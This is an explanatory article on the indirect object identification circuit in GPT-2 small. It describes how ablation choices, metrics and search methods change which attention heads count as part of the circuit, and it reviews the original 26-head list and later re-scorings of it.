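# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small: how its list of components changes with the ablation, the metric and the search method

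## What is the task, and how is a head's part in it measured?

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gets it right almost every time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. Later researchers have tested that list in new ways or searched for their own, and their results differ.

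Much of the difference between lists of the circuit's components comes from measurement. The main evidence about a head comes from disabling it and observing the model's output. There are at least half a dozen ways to disable a head and three common ways to describe the effect, and the choice of method can change the conclusion about the head.

### The sentence and its positions

An IOI sentence opens with a clause that introduces two people, and in its main clause one of them gives something to the other. The giver's name appears twice. In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO), the first "John" is S1, the second "John" is S2, and the final "to" is END. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next word at END.

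Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so that positions line up across sentences. Each template comes in two name orders. With the answer, Mary, added at the end, "Mary and John … John" has the pattern ABBA and "John and Mary … John" has the pattern BABA.

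Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the IO name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time, but its average probability for the IO name was only 49%. The subject's name gets very little probability, so most of the rest presumably goes to words that are neither name, such as "the". To complete a sentence correctly, the model must therefore predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Much of the trouble with measuring IOI comes from confusing these two predictions.

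### What the model is made of

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Hugging Face, which distributes the model, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, the length of the vector the model keeps at each position.

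That running vector is called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. Each head and each MLP reads the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at END and converts it into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A head can affect the logits directly, through the output it adds to the stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components read.

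A head does two jobs, and separate weights control them. One set of weights compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point, and turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. The other set determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Leaving out the normalisation and bias terms, the output at END is

$$h_{\text{END}} = \sum_j A_{\text{END},j}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

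where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $A_{\text{END},j}$ is the attention weight from END to that position, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that does the copying. Suppose a late head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on each "John", and suppose its matrix turns the vector for a name into a push towards that same name. It will then raise the logit for Mary a lot and the logit for John a little.

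Wang and colleagues studied only heads and left the MLPs running in all their experiments. Their list therefore does not cover the MLPs, which GPT-2 small also needs for the task.

### What takes the place of a head's output

Ablating a head means overwriting its output with another value while the rest of the model runs as usual. The Mary sentence is the clean prompt, and we can pair it with "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The second sentence has the same words in the same positions, except for its three unrelated names, so no name repeats and no answer is right. Such sentences are called ABC prompts.

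Zero ablation replaces the head's output on the Mary sentence with zeros. It is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset, and zero ablation removes that offset along with the information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. If those prompts are sentences like the Alice one, the average loses the information specific to Mary but keeps whatever the head writes every time, such as a push towards names in general. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over IOI sentences would keep the information that a name was repeated, which helps solve the task. They also took a separate average for each template, since the same position can hold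 a verb in one template and a name in another.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, such as the Alice sentence. Counterfactual ablation does the same, but the other prompt must match the clean one in everything except the names, as the Alice sentence does. Counterfactual mean ablation uses the head's average output over many such matched prompts.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It also replaces the output with a constant, which they find by gradient descent, starting from the mean and adjusting it until the ablated model's predictions over IOI prompts are as close as possible to the full model's. Every IOI prompt, including the Mary sentence, receives the same constant.

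Gaussian noise is added to the input rather than to a head's output, although studies often list it with the other methods. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, added large random numbers to the embedding of S2, the second "John", and ran the model on the damaged sentence. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the undamaged run to see how far this restored the right answer.

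Different studies use the same word for different ablations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use "resample" for copying from an ABC prompt. Li and Janson use it for copying from a random IOI prompt, which may come from another template, so the head's output at "store" might be replaced by its output at some word in a sentence about Charlie and David having an argument. Studies differ in the same way in their use of "mean".

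| Study | "Mean" averages over | "Resample" copies from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ABC prompts of the same template | not used to score the circuit |
| Miller and colleagues | 100 ABC prompts | an ABC prompt |
| Li and Janson | 20,000 IOI prompts across templates | a random IOI prompt, often from another template |

Miller and colleagues' resampling is thus closer to Li and Janson's counterfactual ablation, though the match is imperfect. Li and Janson describe their counterfactual names as random and distinct, but their printed example replaces Alice, Bob and Alice with Charlie, David and Charlie, which still repeats a name. Such a prompt removes the identity of the repeated name but keeps the repetition, while the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence removes both.

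Miller and colleagues point out that the ablation partly determines what the task is, so different ablations are not just better or worse ways to measure the same quantity. Zero ablation destroys the model's general tendency to predict names, so a circuit that still performs the task under it must include the components that produce this tendency. Mean ablation over ABC prompts preserves the tendency, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

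### Three ways to measure the damage

Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$. The logit difference, the measure that Wang and colleagues used most, is

$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{IO}} - z_{\text{S}}$$

The probability of the IO name depends on the whole vocabulary:

$$P(\text{IO}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{IO}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The KL divergence compares the full model's distribution $P$ with the altered model's distribution $Q$, token by token:

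$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the logit difference, $e^{\text{LD}}$ is the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1 in favour of the IO name.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. The vocabulary has only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", and the full model gives them logits of 5, 2 and 4. One head adds 2 to each name's logit, and another adds 2 to Mary's alone. We zero-ablate each head in turn and assume that nothing later in the model reacts.

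| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | P(Mary) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Without the head that raises both names | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Without the head that raises Mary only | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The two heads look about equally important when measured by probability or KL divergence, but the head that raises both names has no effect on logit difference. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head should not count as part of the IOI circuit, however important it is to the model, and they recommend logit difference partly for this reason. Their argument seems right if the aim is to explain which of the two names GPT-2 small favors, but less obviously right if the aim is to explain how it comes to predict "Mary".

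Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference more than the alternatives but warn that it can rise either because the right name's logit rose or because the wrong name's logit fell. If a corrupted prompt has pushed the model towards the wrong name, any crude damage that flattens the output will lower that name's logit and look like an improvement. They suggest checking the two logits separately.

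KL divergence avoids some of this by counting every departure from the full model's output. Removing a head that normally works against the right answer therefore counts as a change, even though the model then does better at IOI. But KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with either name.

### Nodes and edges

Researchers describe a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or edges that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues treated a head at each token position as a separate node, so a head could belong to the circuit at S2 but not at END.

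Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one receiver gets. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate receivers. By this count, a single head in layer 5 has 224 outgoing edges: 216 into the heads of later layers, seven into MLPs and one directly to the output. A node ablation cuts all of them, whereas an edge ablation might cut only the one that feeds the queries of head 9.9.

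An edge-level circuit can keep some of a head's connections to other components and discard the rest, which a list of heads cannot show. Wang and colleagues identified their circuit's heads with path patching, which also isolates particular routes between components.

### Breaking a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

Most of the ablations above start from the Mary sentence and disrupt part of the model. An experimenter can also start from the Alice sentence, where nothing supports the answer "Mary", and copy in one head's output from the Mary sentence to see whether this restores that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first approach noising and the second denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, still uses these terms,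 providing both modes with the same interpretation.

For the repairing direction, Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that different prompts are comparable:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means restoring the head recovers the full clean performance, and 0 means it changes nothing. All the logit differences use the same two names.

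Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which a component C takes input from A and B. If C works only when both inputs are intact, breaking either one ruins the output, so noising finds both. Repairing A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, and the same is true in reverse, so denoising finds neither. If C works when either input is intact, breaking A alone has no effect because B is still intact, but repairing A alone restores the output. GPT-2 small has several redundant heads for IOI that behave like this second case, so a study that only breaks components one at a time can miss them.

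### Scoring a list and searching for one

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues ran clean IOI prompts and replaced every node outside their circuit with its ABC mean. They measured faithfulness as the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

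Miller and colleagues report the ratio instead, as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A perfect match is 100%. The percentage can exceed 100% if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's, and it falls below zero if the circuit gives the subject's name a higher logit than the IO name. Li and Janson use KL divergence, where a perfect match is zero and no circuit can score better than the full model.

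Another version of the test corrupts the prompt and restores the circuit's clean outputs. Miller and colleagues note that this is not equivalent to ablating everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt, because the restored signal can also travel through connections the circuit does not include, whereas ablation keeps it inside the circuit.

All of these tests score an existing list of components, while a search produces a list. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction between confirmatory experiments, which usually patch many components at once to check a hypothesis, and exploratory ones, which usually sweep through components one at a time to form one. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which they describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC ablates the model's edges one by one and permanently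 removes each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

Scoring a circuit and searching for one both depend on the ablation and the metric. Rerunning a search with zeros in place of ABC means may change the list of heads. If someone only rescores the 26 heads that way, the score may fall sharply, but the list stays the same, and the new score doesn't show which heads to add or drop.

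Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled directly from a short program, so every connection's purpose was known. The only information the program needed from one edge was the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. That edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. Three search methods based on resampling had seemed to fail on this model because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues applied the methods at the level of edges and scored them against the reference circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

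## Which heads did the original study list, and why?

Wang and colleagues built their list by working backwards from the output. They looked first for heads that act directly on the output, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on towards the start of the sentence. They developed a technique called path patching to measure, at each step, how much one head affects another without counting what happens in between.

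### Path patching

Path patching involves a sender, which is one head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either an input to a later head (its queries, keys or values) or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Suppose the sender is 7.3 and the receiver is the query input of 9.9. The procedure uses the Mary sentence and its ABC counterpart, the Alice sentence:

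1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Set up a new run on the Mary sentence. Give 7.3 its output from the Alice sentence, and hold every other head at its saved output from the Mary sentence.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and the normalisation recompute as usual.
4. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from what now reaches it.
5. Run the Mary sentence one last time, insert the recorded query into 9.9, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

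If the logit difference is lower than in a normal run, head 7.3 was raising it through the queries of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Step 2 distinguishes this method from ordinary patching. Head 7.3 can also affect 9.9 indirectly, for instance by changing the input, and therefore the output, of 8.6. Holding 8.6 fixed blocks that route but not routes through MLPs, which Wang and colleagues treat as part of the direct connection between two heads. An effect they attribute to 7.3 may therefore include the effects of the MLPs in layers 7 and 8.

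### The heads that write a name

The first search used the heads at END as senders and the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The first three attend from END to the IO name with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Across 500 examples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pushed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. They also took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's copying matrix, and converted the result to logits, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for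 an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. With the sign of the copying matrix reversed, they passed the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They belong in the circuit because they have a large effect on the logit difference, even though they reduce it.

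### The heads that steer attention away from John

A name mover copies whatever it attends to, so Wang and colleagues next had to explain why it attends to "Mary". Attention depends on queries and keys. They reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably holds little about the task, because the model computes it before reading the second "John". They therefore searched only for heads that affect the name movers' queries at END. This was reasonable, but it would have missed a head that worked mainly through the name movers' keys or values.

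Wang and colleagues singled out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching the paths from all four at once moved the name movers' attention from the IO name towards S1, so they called these heads S-inhibition heads.

These heads attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, and their output contains two kinds of information. The token signal is the identity of the repeated name, and it makes the name movers attend less to "John" wherever that name occurs. The position signal is the location of S1, and it makes them attend less to that location, whatever name is there.

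Wang and colleagues separated the two by running the model on IOI sentences while giving the S-inhibition heads their outputs from altered sentences. Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the altered version of the Mary sentence. John is still the repeated name, so the token signal is unchanged. But S1 now sits in the first name slot, which holds "Mary" in the original, so the position signal is inverted. Other alterations swap in random names or make Mary the repeated name. The logit differences were:

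| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the baseline. Position matters more than twice as much as token identity, so when the two signals conflict, the model's preference follows position.

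The position information seems to be relative. When the altered sentences had longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2, patching barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

### The heads that notice the repetition

The S-inhibition heads pass on the location of S1 while attending to S2, so earlier heads must already have moved that information to S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values at S2 identified four of these earlier heads. Two of the four, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads.

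The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the logit of B when A appears again. It relies on previous token heads, which record at each word what the word before it was. The record of "John" at "went" lets an induction head at the second "John" find "went". In most text the head would then help to predict "went", but in this circuit its output serves as a pointer to S1 and a sign that the name has occurred before.

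Wang and colleagues found the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, by patching paths into the induction heads' keys at S1+1, the word after S1. Patching paths into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys instead of their values revealed three more heads. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also spreads attention over the words in between. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 but also to words before S1. Head 5.8 attends to S1+1 more than to any other word except the first token of the prompt, but with a weight below 0.1. Wang and colleagues called 0.10 a fuzzy duplicate token head and the other two fuzzy induction heads, and guessed that these heads amplify the position signal.

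Outside the IOI task, the clear-cut heads still do what they are named for. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name.

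A further test suggests that the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal but not the token signal. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The S-inhibition heads presumably read the token signal directly from S2.

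The induction and duplicate token heads looked necessary only after the team switched to averaging over ABC prompts for the ablation. An earlier version of the work averaged over IOI prompts, which preserves the fact that a name was repeated, and knocking out these heads then had little effect.

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages that mention Mary a second time, in an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the subject's name (here, John) scored higher than the correct name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of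 these passages without knowing the circuit.

### The backups

Every class contained more than one head, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some heads that duplicated others. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the first path patching experiment, from each head to the logits, with the name movers still disabled. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most. The negative head 10.7 now had a positive effect, as did some S-inhibition heads. They set aside the heads they had already classified and kept the eight others whose effect was above 2%: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

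These backup name movers behave differently from one another before the knockout. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act like weak name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to the IO name and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to S1 and mostly copies the subject's name, and 9.7 attends to S2, which also favors the wrong name. The researchers chose these heads for their effect in one damaged version of the model, using a cut-off that could easily have been 1% or 3%, so the membership of this class depends more on a decision by the researchers than that of any other class.

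### The full list

*Ioi official*, the documentation for the AutoCircuit software library's reconstruction of the circuit, lists the same 26 heads and assigns each class of heads to one token position.

| Heads | Role | Position | Experiment that admitted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover: copies the IO name | END | Patching the path to the logits lowered the logit difference |
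| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover: pushes down the name it attends to | END | Patching the path to the logits raised the logit difference |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition: steers name movers away from the subject | END | Path to the name movers' queries |
| 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token: attends from S2 to S1 | S2 | Path to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| 0.10 | Fuzzy duplicate token | S2 | Path to the S-inhibition heads' keys |
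| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction: attends from S2 to S1+1 | S2 | Path to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| 5.8, 5.9 | Fuzzy induction | S2 | Path to the S-inhibition heads' keys |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token: records S1 at the next word | S1+1 | Path to the induction heads' keys |
| 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup name mover: takes over when the name movers fail | END | Path to the logits after knocking out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with an effect above 2% |

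Counting each head at each token position separately, the circuit is 1.1% of what it could have included.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find connections, such as the one from head 0.10 to the S-inhibition heads' keys. But as AutoCircuit points out, they scored the circuit by ablating heads, not individual connections. Including head 0.10 in the circuit therefore kept all its connections at S2.

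Wang and colleagues' abstracts for ICLR 2023 and a NeurIPS 2022 workshop give a total of 28 heads in 7 classes, but the full paper gives 26 throughout and names 26 in its tables. The 28-head abstracts share wording that the full paper's abstract lacks, including a description of IOI as a task that "requires logical reasoning". The most likely explanation is that the conference pages kept an abstract from an earlier draft. The abstracts don't name the heads, so they don't show which two were dropped.

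### Why 26 heads and not 13?

The 26-head circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit they called naive, made up of the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, and two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes (presumably the ones that are not fuzzy). Its gap from the full model was only 0.1.

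The shorter list is better if judged only by faithfulness. Doubling the number of heads made the circuit match the full model less closely, probably in large part because the added heads include the two negative name movers, which lower the logit difference.

The argument for the longer list rests on a second criterion, completeness. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gets the right answer if either one works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. The omission shows up when the same heads are removed from both the circuit and the model. Without $C_1$, the proposed circuit is empty and fails, while the model carries on using $C_2$. Wang and colleagues therefore define an incompleteness score for any set $K$ of heads in the circuit:

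$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

$F(C \setminus K)$ is the average logit difference of the circuit without $K$, and $F(M \setminus K)$ is that of the full model without $K$. A complete circuit has a low score for every $K$. When $K$ is empty, the score equals the faithfulness gap, so completeness is a stricter criterion than faithfulness.

The obvious test is to remove the name movers. Without them, the full model keeps 95% of its logit difference, or about 3.4. The naive circuit has no other heads whose role is to copy the name, and it does far worse. The longer circuit still has eight backup name movers.

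A list of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so Wang and colleagues knocked out randomly chosen sets and whole classes, such as all the S-inhibition heads. The 26-head circuit had low incompleteness scores on all these sets, but the naive circuit often performed much worse than the full model after the same knockouts.

*Interpretability in the Wild* then used a greedy search to look for bad cases. The search built up $K$ one head at a time, at each step drawing a few heads at random and adding the one with the largest effect. It found sets for which the 26-head circuit's score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. The naive circuit had similarly high scores, so both circuits failed this test, and the larger circuit's 13 extra heads did not improve the result.

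(The paper is inconsistent about what the search maximised. According to the main text it was the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own logit difference the most. The sets it found are counterexamples either way.)

Wang and colleagues could not interpret the failures, because the sets mix heads from several classes. One set contains heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7, and another contains 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. However, all four sets that they print contain at least one previous token head and at least one induction head. This could mean that GPT-2 small has other ways of detecting a repeated name that the list leaves out, but four sets are weak evidence.

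The evidence shows only that the 26-head list is more complete than the 13-head list. The longer list accounts for the most visible redundancy in the model, which the shorter one does not, but neither includes everything the model can use.

### Does every head on the list matter?

A circuit could pass the completeness test simply by including too much, so Wang and colleagues added a third criterion, minimality. For each head $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this score is high:

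$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The score measures how much difference removing $v$ makes once $K$ has been removed. In the example with two identical circuits, removing a part of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ is intact, but every part of $C_1$ becomes essential once $C_2$ is removed.

For most heads, Wang and colleagues let $K$ be the rest of the head's class, and for others they chose it more carefully. All 26 heads scored at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. The individual results vary a great deal, as these examples show:

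| Head | Already removed | Logit difference before removing the head | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | none | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.1, 3.0 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| 7.3 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 11.2 | the name movers and four backups | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 9.0 | the name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |
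| 11.9 | the name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Some heads clearly belong on the list. Removing head 0.1 after the other duplicate token heads lowers the logit difference by 1.30, more than a third of the full model's 3.56. Removing 0.10, a fuzzy duplicate token head, after the others in its group lowers it by 1.06, which is a lot for a head that is apparently missing from the naive circuit.

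Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers, yet removing it after the other two raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Presumably the remaining heads more than compensate for its loss. Because the score is an absolute value, this change of 0.20 counts in favour of keeping 9.6, even though the circuit does better without it. The absolute value is needed for the negative name movers, which matter because they lower the logit difference, but it means that a head can score highly without helping the circuit.

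Heads 9.0 and 11.9 are at the other extreme, each accounting for about 0.04 of 3.56, or 1.1%, and only after the circuit has lost most of its ability to do the task. The criterion requires just one set $K$ in which a head matters, and each head has more than 33 million candidate sets. Passing at 1.1% with a hand-picked set is therefore weak evidence that the circuit needs either head. Wang and colleagues also say that some heads contribute little.

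The table is also inconsistent with the faithfulness test. A gap of 0.46 puts the intact circuit's logit difference at 3.10, or 87% of the full model's, but the minimality results start from 2.62, or 74%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. The lower starting point affects the absolute values more than the differences between rows, but it makes some comparisons uncertain. For instance, without the three name movers, the circuit scores 2.11 in this table, while the full model scores about 3.4. If these scores are comparable, the eight backups restore only part of what the full model restores.

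### The MLPs

The 87% score is for 26 heads plus all 12 MLPs, since Wang and colleagues did not remove any MLPs. They focused on heads because only heads can move information from one word to another, which IOI requires.

In a separate experiment, "Interpretability in the Wild" also knocked out the MLPs. Knocking out the first one, MLP 0, reverses the sign of the logit difference, so "John" gets a higher logit than "Mary". Knocking out any other single MLP has little effect. Knocking out all the others together, with MLP 0 intact, lowers the logit difference to −1.1, about as low as knocking out MLP 0 alone does. The later MLPs are therefore also necessary as a group, but testing them one at a time misses this, much as it would have missed the backup heads.

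The role of MLP 0 may be quite general. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took each name's vector from the stream after MLP 0, not from the raw embedding. AutoCircuit includes a reduced version of the circuit that keeps the connections of MLP 0 and drops those of the other MLPs, on the grounds that most of them are probably unimportant, but describes it as a very rough attempt. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, which Nanda recorded with three of the paper's authors, he shares a list of open problems from one of them, Variengien. The list includes the role of the MLPs in IOI, which Variengien rates as hard.

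## Does the original list still pass when it is scored in other ways?

Wang and colleagues got the 87% score by ablating heads, keeping track of token positions and using averages over ABC prompts, but they could reasonably have done any of these differently. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They also reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings, so there was no standard procedure to compare against.

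### Edges, positions and averages

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by ablating whole heads, which left intact some connections that are not in their graph, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the graph, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%. In a post about their paper, they put the average close to 150%.

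A score of 150% is further from a perfect match than 87%, because the isolated circuit favors Mary over John much more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Presumably some of the connections that the edge test cuts weaken that preference in the full model. The result matters because the edge test, with its token positions, is the closest match to the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

Other changes lowered the score. It fell when Miller and colleagues replaced the ABC mean with the output from a single ABC prompt, though the drop was statistically significant only for node ablation (p = 0.00001), not for edge ablation. It also fell consistently when they ignored the circuit's token positions and ablated at every position.

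The score also rises with the number of ABC prompts in the average, and averaging over about four prompts reproduces the original 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect an oversight, because the public code for the circuit divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, so each average covers only a few. They think a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a smooth one just removes information. Resampling is in effect an average over one prompt, so this might also explain its lower scores.

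Prompts with the BABA name order scored systematically higher than ABBA prompts. This may have little to do with the manual circuit, because in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that an automated search found using only ABBA prompts also scored higher on BABA prompts (0.20) than on ABBA prompts (−0.12).

### Average first or divide first?

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then compared the two averages. One could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be:

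| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The circuit seems slightly too weak when we divide the averages (2 / 2.25, or 89%), but much too strong when we average the percentages (137.5%).

The first calculation is a weighted average of the percentages, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. Prompt 1 gets eight ninths of the weight. The second calculation weights all prompts equally, which makes it unstable when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%.

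Miller and colleagues consider the second calculation more natural, and it gave the IOI circuit substantially higher scores. A peer reviewer of the original paper had already raised the issue. Wang and colleagues replied that the order made no difference because averaging is linear, but that argument holds only for subtraction, not for division.

Neither calculation seems ideal. Averaging the size of the gap on each prompt, without dividing, would give 0.75 in the example. The gap between the two averages is only 0.25, because the circuit's shortfall on one prompt partly cancels its excess on the other.

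The order of averaging probably also explains part of the gap between 87% and 150%, since the 150% appears to come from percentages for individual prompts. It does not explain why edges scored higher than nodes, because Miller and colleagues plotted both the same way.

Scores vary enormously between individual prompts. Some exceed 10,000%, presumably because of near-zero denominators like the one above. But Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores spans up to about 50 percentage points, which a few odd prompts cannot explain. They conclude that the circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences.

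In their companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, the original team report that the full model's logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40%, which they could not explain. They thought different templates probably use slightly different circuits, and that they had found the circuit most active across the whole set.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

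GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so its errors hardly affect an average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scores the 26 heads separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Its faithfulness score is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model, so it is not directly comparable to the 87%.

| Ablation | Faithfulness | Same choice as the model when it is right | Same choice as the model when it is wrong |
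|---|---|---|---|
| ABC mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ABC resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

(With optimal ablation, faithfulness was 0.906 and the circuit reproduced 10.0% of the errors.)

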